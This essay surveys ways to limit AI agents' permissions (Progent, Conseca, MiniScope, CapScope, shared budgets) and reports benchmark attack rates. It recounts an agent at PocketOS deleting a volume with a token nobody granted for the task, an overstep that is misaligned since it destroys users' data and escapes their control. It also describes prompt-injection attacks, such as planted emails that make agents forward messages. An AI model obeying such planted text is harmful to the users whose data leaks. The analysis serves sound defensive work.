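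An agent overreaches when it pursues the user's goal by means the user did not grant. The model in Anthropic's example had a clear task, and a clearer instruction would not have helped it know whose token it was using. Developers can train models to stop and ask when they lack access. Companies can't verify how well that training has worked, so they also need to set limits outside the model and keep other people's credentials off the machine. A written rule against using such credentials is worth including, but PocketOS's rule against destructive commands shows that written rules guarantee little on their own.

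An agent is hijacked when somebody else supplies its goal. This can happen even when Mary's instruction is clear and the model faithfully follows the text it is given. The remedy is to control which sources can influence which decisions, and to limit the agent's permissions so that a stranger gains little by taking it over. Asking Mary to confirm helps if the stranger's request looks odd to her, but does little good if all she can see is an unfamiliar server address.

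The cloud's log doesn't distinguish the three cases, so an investigator needs the record of the agent's session, which contains Mary's instruction, everything the agent read and the text the model generated. Planted text in what the agent read suggests hijacking, while generated text that mentions a limit the agent then broke suggests overreach.

A single incident can involve both overreach and a mistaken assumption. At PocketOS, the agent overreached by using a token that nobody had given it for the task. If its later explanation is right, it also wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. A clear label on the volume might have corrected that assumption, but the token would still have been in the file.

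## Limiting an agent's access to its task

A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting a volume, even if the agent was wrong about staging. But whoever issues such a token has to know which permissions the task needs, and that depends on how the agent carries it out.

Zhou and Zhang express the aim as a condition on the agent's plan, which is the series of operations it intends to carry out. In simplified notation:

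```
plan ∈ { plans that meet the goal well enough }
permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions available under the grant
```

Suppose Mary's company runs a staging copy of the booking service, and she asks her agent to make it available at test.example.com. In the "attach" plan, the agent adds the domain to the running service and creates a record that points browsers to the service. In the "rebuild" plan, which an agent might choose after an error message, the agent deletes the staging service and creates a new one with the domain already in its settings.

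```
Grant:         { read service, add domain, edit records }
Attach plan:   { read service, add domain, edit records }
Rebuild plan:  { read service, delete service, create service, edit records }
```

Both plans end with a working service at the right address, but only the attach plan meets the condition.

The rebuild plan requires permission to delete the service, so a system that takes the plan as given and correctly calculates the fewest permissions it needs will include deletion. Zhou and Zhang conclude that an agent should compare plans before anybody assigns permissions. If no adequate plan fits the grant, the agent can request a specific extension, propose a lesser result or ask Mary to clarify the goal.

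### Rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For Mary's job, the list could be:

```
allow read_service  when service = "booking-staging"
allow add_domain    when service = "booking-staging" and domain = "test.example.com"
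allow edit_record   when name = "test.example.com"
```

When the model proposes a call, Progent checks for a rule that forbids it, then for one that allows it. If it finds neither, it blocks the call and returns the reason so the model can try something else. The rebuild plan would fail at the deletion because no rule covers deleting a service.

People can write permanent rules by hand, such as a company-wide ban on deleting production services, and rules for a single task cannot override them. Writing new rules by hand for every task is impractical, so a language model does this:

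1. Before the agent reads anything else, the model writes a policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It does not see the result of the call at this stage, so planted text in the result cannot influence the decision.
3. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by calculation, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not.

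Progent adopts a narrower policy automatically, but it adopts a wider one only if a person approves it or a setting the user chose in advance allows it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which the agent comes across planted instructions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies.

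| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written once and never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every wider policy approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates on, a careful reviewer checks the first policy and every wider one | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules that drew on extra human knowledge reduced the success rate to zero.

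That zero shows what correct rules can do, but it doesn't measure how often people write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. It also warns that planted text could lead the update step to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step prevents this if somebody refuses the bad updates.

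Progent treats the user's request as trusted and does not try to stop attacks that stay within the rules. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks, in which planted text steered the agent to another hotel, from AgentDojo. They argued that an attacker who controls the source could change the information in it instead. The stranger's server address got into Mary's guide this way, and a rule that lets the agent edit the record without specifying the address would let it enter the stranger's.

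### Policies from trusted information

Progent's policy model sometimes reads text that an attacker could have written. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid this in a system called Conseca:

1. The agent's developer decides which information outsiders are unlikely to control. In the prototype, this included email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails.
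2. A language model receives the user's request, the trusted information and the documentation of the tools. It writes a policy with a reason for each rule.
3. An ordinary program checks each proposed action against the policy. If it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent.

In one example, a user named Alice asked an agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy allowed the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It prohibited deleting any email.

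Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks on a Linux machine and averaged the results of five runs. They also asked the agent, in a planted email, to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
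| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is the correct behavior, but the test used only one planted email, so it is weak evidence. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both that model and GPT-4o date from 2024, so current models could produce quite different figures in both sets of tests.

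Conseca depends on the developer's choice of what to trust. A folder name may be unsafe if an outsider can choose it, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

Progent and Conseca can set conditions on each input of a tool. Many services only offer a fixed list of OAuth scopes, so the agent's access has to be put together from those. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the choice:

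1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
3. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user to grant them.
4. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope, which checks each call and attaches the user's real credential if the call is within the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues set the cost of a scope to the number of different calls it allows. Let x be 1 for a scope that the solver selects and 0 for one it leaves out. The solver then has to:

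```
minimise     the sum of cost(scope) × x(scope)
such that    at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan
```

Suppose Mary's agent needs to list the domains and add one, and her provider offers three scopes. "Account overview" allows 4 calls, including listing domains. "Domain settings" allows 10, including both calls the agent needs. "Full access" allows 60. Choosing the narrowest scope separately for each call would give the agent both "Account overview" and "Domain settings", whose call counts add up to 14. The solver selects only "Domain settings", with 10 calls, so the agent doesn't get access to the rest of the overview. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 calls can be authorised in more than one way.

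Counting the calls a scope allows is a crude measure of risk. A scope with one call that deletes everything would rank as less risky than a scope with five calls that only read. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading public events ranks as broader than the general scope for reading events because it supports more calls. Ibrahim and Li note that narrowing a delegation requires ordering scopes by their meaning, and that this order differs between domains. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. If one ten-call scope included billing data and another included deleting domains, the count would give no basis for choosing between them. Developers can replace the measure, but then somebody has to decide how harmful each call is.

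Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added and how often it asked the user, but not how many attacks it would stop. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. Using the solver, they also found six real connectors that had more access than they needed.

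MiniScope is designed on the assumption that the model may write a bad plan and that the user will refuse it. If the agent submits the rebuild plan, MiniScope will prompt Mary for permission to delete the service, but she will not learn from its calculation that the attach plan exists.

### Matching scopes to the words of the task

A system can also choose the scopes based on the task. According to Zhou and Zhang, El Helou and colleagues (2025) issue tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task. For Mary's job, such a system would compare her request with the descriptions of the available scopes. It should put the scope for managing domains in the agent's token and leave out the one for deleting services. The service would then check the token as usual. The agent could still propose the rebuild plan, but its token would not allow the deletion.

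Limiting an agent's access to its task depends on matching permissions to the task, which a model may have to do. The nearest evidence comes from MiniScope's evaluation, in which Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the least permissions needed. Commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. A wrong choice can either leave the agent with access it doesn't need or make the task fail.

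An agent's access cannot be narrower than the available scopes, even when they are matched perfectly to its task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as making a transfer, while a task implies a particular transfer with an amount and a recipient. It proposes PAuth, which derives the particular operations from the user's words and puts them in signed messages that the service can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) credits PAuth with addressing the gap between permissions and intent, but warns that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request could produce a wider set of operations than the user intended.

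### Asking the user

According to Zhu and colleagues, products differ in how often they ask the user for confirmation. Anthropic's Claude, when connected to a customer's own MCP servers, shows the user every call and waits for approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks only about actions it classes as high risk, such as using the network. The Gmail and Slack connectors for ChatGPT and Claude ask once, when the user sets them up. Agents that people build for themselves often do not ask at all.

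Asking the user to approve every call gives them the most chances to catch a mistake, but they may stop reading the questions. MiniScope asks fewer questions by asking only about scopes the agent does not yet have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. Permanent approval reduces the number of questions further, but also restores the standing access that task limits were supposed to replace.

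These figures estimate how often MiniScope would ask questions, but they don't measure how carefully people would answer, because a simulated user does not get tired. Zhu and colleagues say that frequent questions often lead to "decision fatigue", and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that phone users grant apps too many permissions in order to use them. Neither group tested how people respond to an agent's questions. Progent's 0% doesn't show how people would respond either, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who always refused malicious recipients and never gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool for sending money.

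The 1.0% figure is more informative because it comes from simulating a user who approves everything. The gap between this user and a perfect reviewer was one percentage point. Attacks written to make the policy model widen the rules raised the careless user's figure only slightly. In these tests, most of the protection therefore came from the policy model rather than the reviewer, whose approval was needed for only 6% of policy updates.

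Users may also overlook an unwanted permission in a request they were expecting. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. MiniScope already has read-only access and now requests full access to send and delete messages. If the user is attentive and refuses, she also blocks the reply she wanted. But replying required a new permission anyway, so she could easily approve the request without noticing the word "delete".

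Zhou and Zhang suggest combining related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. For her staging job, Mary could approve one sentence, "add test.example.com to the staging booking service", instead of three calls. She would be more likely to read it and could more easily spot a deletion that did not belong.

### When the plan is not known in advance

An agent may have to start work before anybody can list the permissions it needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Conseca's policy model cannot read the email, so it cannot predict which actions the agent will need to take. It can write either a policy loose enough to allow anything the manager might ask or one that blocks most of the work.

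Progent would let the agent's policy expand as the agent reads. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a to-do list in an email includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to Slack. Progent proposes adding tools for reading emails and posting to Slack, and this expansion requires approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the policy model proposes allowing this, the solver will detect another expansion, which also requires approval.

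The solver cannot distinguish the legitimate expansion from the malicious one, because both come from an email and allow new calls. The approver therefore has to know that the user trusted the to-do list and not the later message. On AgentDojo, allowing expansions improved both task completion and security compared with a policy fixed at the start, which suggests that fixed policies hinder real work.

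CapScope, from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets an upper limit on a coding agent's authority. A model predicts the authority the whole task will need before it can see any text from the code repository or any tool output. When the agent delegates part of the work, the sub-agent gets a share of this authority. Text planted by an attacker cannot raise the limit, because the limit is set before the model can read that text. The limit also cannot be raised later to meet a legitimate need that the model failed to predict.

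Zhou and Zhang recommend approving a task in stages. Mary could first give the agent read-only access to the staging service's settings. Once the agent knew how the service handled domains, it could look for a plan within the access she had already granted, and ask for more only if it found none. This approach suits tasks where reading is harmless, but helps less when the information the agent needs to read is confidential.

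### Limits that get lost on the way

A service may enforce a much wider limit than the one the user approved. The example in which approval to send Alice one summary became a general permission to send mail was constructed, but the cause is common. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed ordinary applications that connect to Google accounts and concluded that Google's scopes are too coarse for their needs, so the applications have to fetch more data than necessary and filter it themselves. An agent connected through the same scopes would receive the same unneeded data.

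In a real case at PocketOS, Crane intended a token to be used only for domains. That restriction existed only in Crane's mind, so nobody made an error when Railway checked the token.

The developer can repair such a loss by adding the missing restriction to the service's own checks, or by enforcing it before the request reaches the service, as Progent and MiniScope do. Ready-made toolkits may not include such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. These toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent receives, but by default they do not check whether each call is authorised.

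A check before the request also needs an accurate description of what each tool does. Suppose the tool for adding a domain starts sending a copy of the service's settings to an outside company that issues certificates. Its name and inputs have not changed, so Mary's rules still allow it, although she never agreed to the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would specify what data a tool may access, who may receive it and what the tool may change. A program could compare these with the approved policy. Someone would have to update the contracts whenever a tool changed, and for an outside service they would have to rely partly on what its supplier discloses.

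### Limits shared by several agents

Some limits apply to a whole task. Suppose Mary lets her agent buy one domain name, and the agent passes the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. If each sub-agent buys one, both stay within their own limits, but together they exceed Mary's.

Narrowing permissions at each step does not prevent this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines what happens when one scope passes through another:

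```
allowed resources:          R1 ∩ R2
allowed actions:            A1 ∩ A2
allowed data:               D1 ∩ D2
forbidden combinations:     X1 ∪ X2
```

The allowed sets can only shrink and the forbidden set can only grow, but "buy a domain" is in both scopes, so their intersection still contains it. The sets do not record how many times the agents have used it. According to Zhou and Zhang, *Bounded Agents* therefore also tracks budgets and past actions, and its guarantee assumes the system makes one decision at a time.

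Zhou and Zhang would have the agents draw on a single record, in which checking the remaining number and reserving a purchase happen as one step:

| | Separate limits | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks | 1 left, buys | 1 left, reserves it and buys |
| Agent B asks | 1 left, buys | 0 left, refused |
| Domains bought | 2 | 1 |

Conventional software has long used such reservations. It also gives each purchase an identifier, so that a seller who receives the same request twice can ignore the second. This is harder with an agent, because if its request times out, it may try another tool or seller, and the new attempt will not share the old one's identifier. The record therefore has to count the original purchase as made until somebody finds out whether it went through. Otherwise, Mary may end up with two domains even with a single agent.

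A limit can also change between approval and action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when market conditions reduce the amount it may trade. Shajari gives each authorisation a version number, and the last program before the broker rejects any order with an old number. In tests with a simulated broker, the program refused stale orders. The check works only if every order reaches the broker through that program, and it cannot stop an order the broker has already received.

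### Narrow access, lost work and undoing mistakes

In the tests by Tsai and Bagdasarian, Conseca reduced the number of completed tasks from 14.0 to 12.0. Some tasks failed only because the policy blocked the agent from creating an empty file before writing a summary, a step the task did not strictly require, and the agent did not find another way. A better agent would probably lose fewer tasks to the same policy.

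The fixed rule against deletion reduced task completion almost as much, to 12.2 tasks, yet failed to stop the inappropriate forwarding. The rule against all changes stopped the forwarding but also kept the agent from completing any tasks. A rule's precision therefore matters more than its strictness. Shi and colleagues found the same when they compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools the task does not seem to need. With that defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because a tool is either missing when the agent needs it or available with any input an attacker chooses.

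Precise rules take effort to write and can still block the right action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a system prevents. It also notes that the field has no agreed criteria. The available figures come from different benchmarks, agents and attacks, so they cannot show which of these systems is best.

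Users could give agents wider access if the agents' actions were easy to reverse. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest an "undo-log" that would let users review an agent's actions and reverse some of them, and Railway's delay on deletions serves a similar purpose. Reversal also helps when an agent makes a mistake within the access it was granted, such as deleting the wrong test disk, if the user notices in time.

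Making actions reversible does not protect confidentiality. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund can compensate for an unwanted purchase, but no later action can take back information once somebody has received it. A change to the domain record is only partly reversible. Mary can restore the old server address in seconds, but she cannot take back the bookings that customers sent to the stranger in the meantime. Reversibility is therefore a good reason to relax limits on deleting and changing things within a company, but a poor one for relaxing limits on sending data or money out of it.

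### Limits outside the model and judgement within it

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for external limits on the ground that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, whether it is confused, hijacked or deliberately evading its instructions. Such limits also spare companies from having to predict how the next version of a model will behave. Tests of Progent support the case for external limits. Without any added defence, 6.8% of AgentDojo's planted instructions succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

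The same tests also support the opposing view, that much depends on the model's own judgement. Without any defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, so the difference between the two models was far larger than the improvement Progent made to the better one. External limits also don't control the choices an agent makes within its grant, and no rule can list those choices in advance.

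Shajari concludes that companies need stronger external controls because they cannot count on an agent to show the restraint of an employee. Shajari also accepts that writing a requirement into a policy offers no protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. For such requirements, the model's judgement is the only safeguard when the agent acts.

Developers can try to improve that judgement. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to give sub-agents only the tools and files they need. In a task about a disputed land boundary, the model delegated work to image, survey and legal analysts. It gave them narrower access than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This is one example, chosen as a case study. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines a simpler approach, telling the model how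 much power each tool has.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Progent and Conseca also rely on a model to interpret the user's request, although they protect the model's judgement from interference.

External limits should come first wherever somebody can name the harmful operation in advance, such as deleting a service during a domain job. Blocking that deletion doesn't prevent anything Mary wants done, so a model that usually behaves well is no substitute for the block. But suppose that test.example.com already points to a demonstration that a colleague is about to show a customer. Mary has forgotten this, her rules allow the edit, and she has approved it. The agent reads the existing record before changing it, and whether it stops to ask her depends on the model.
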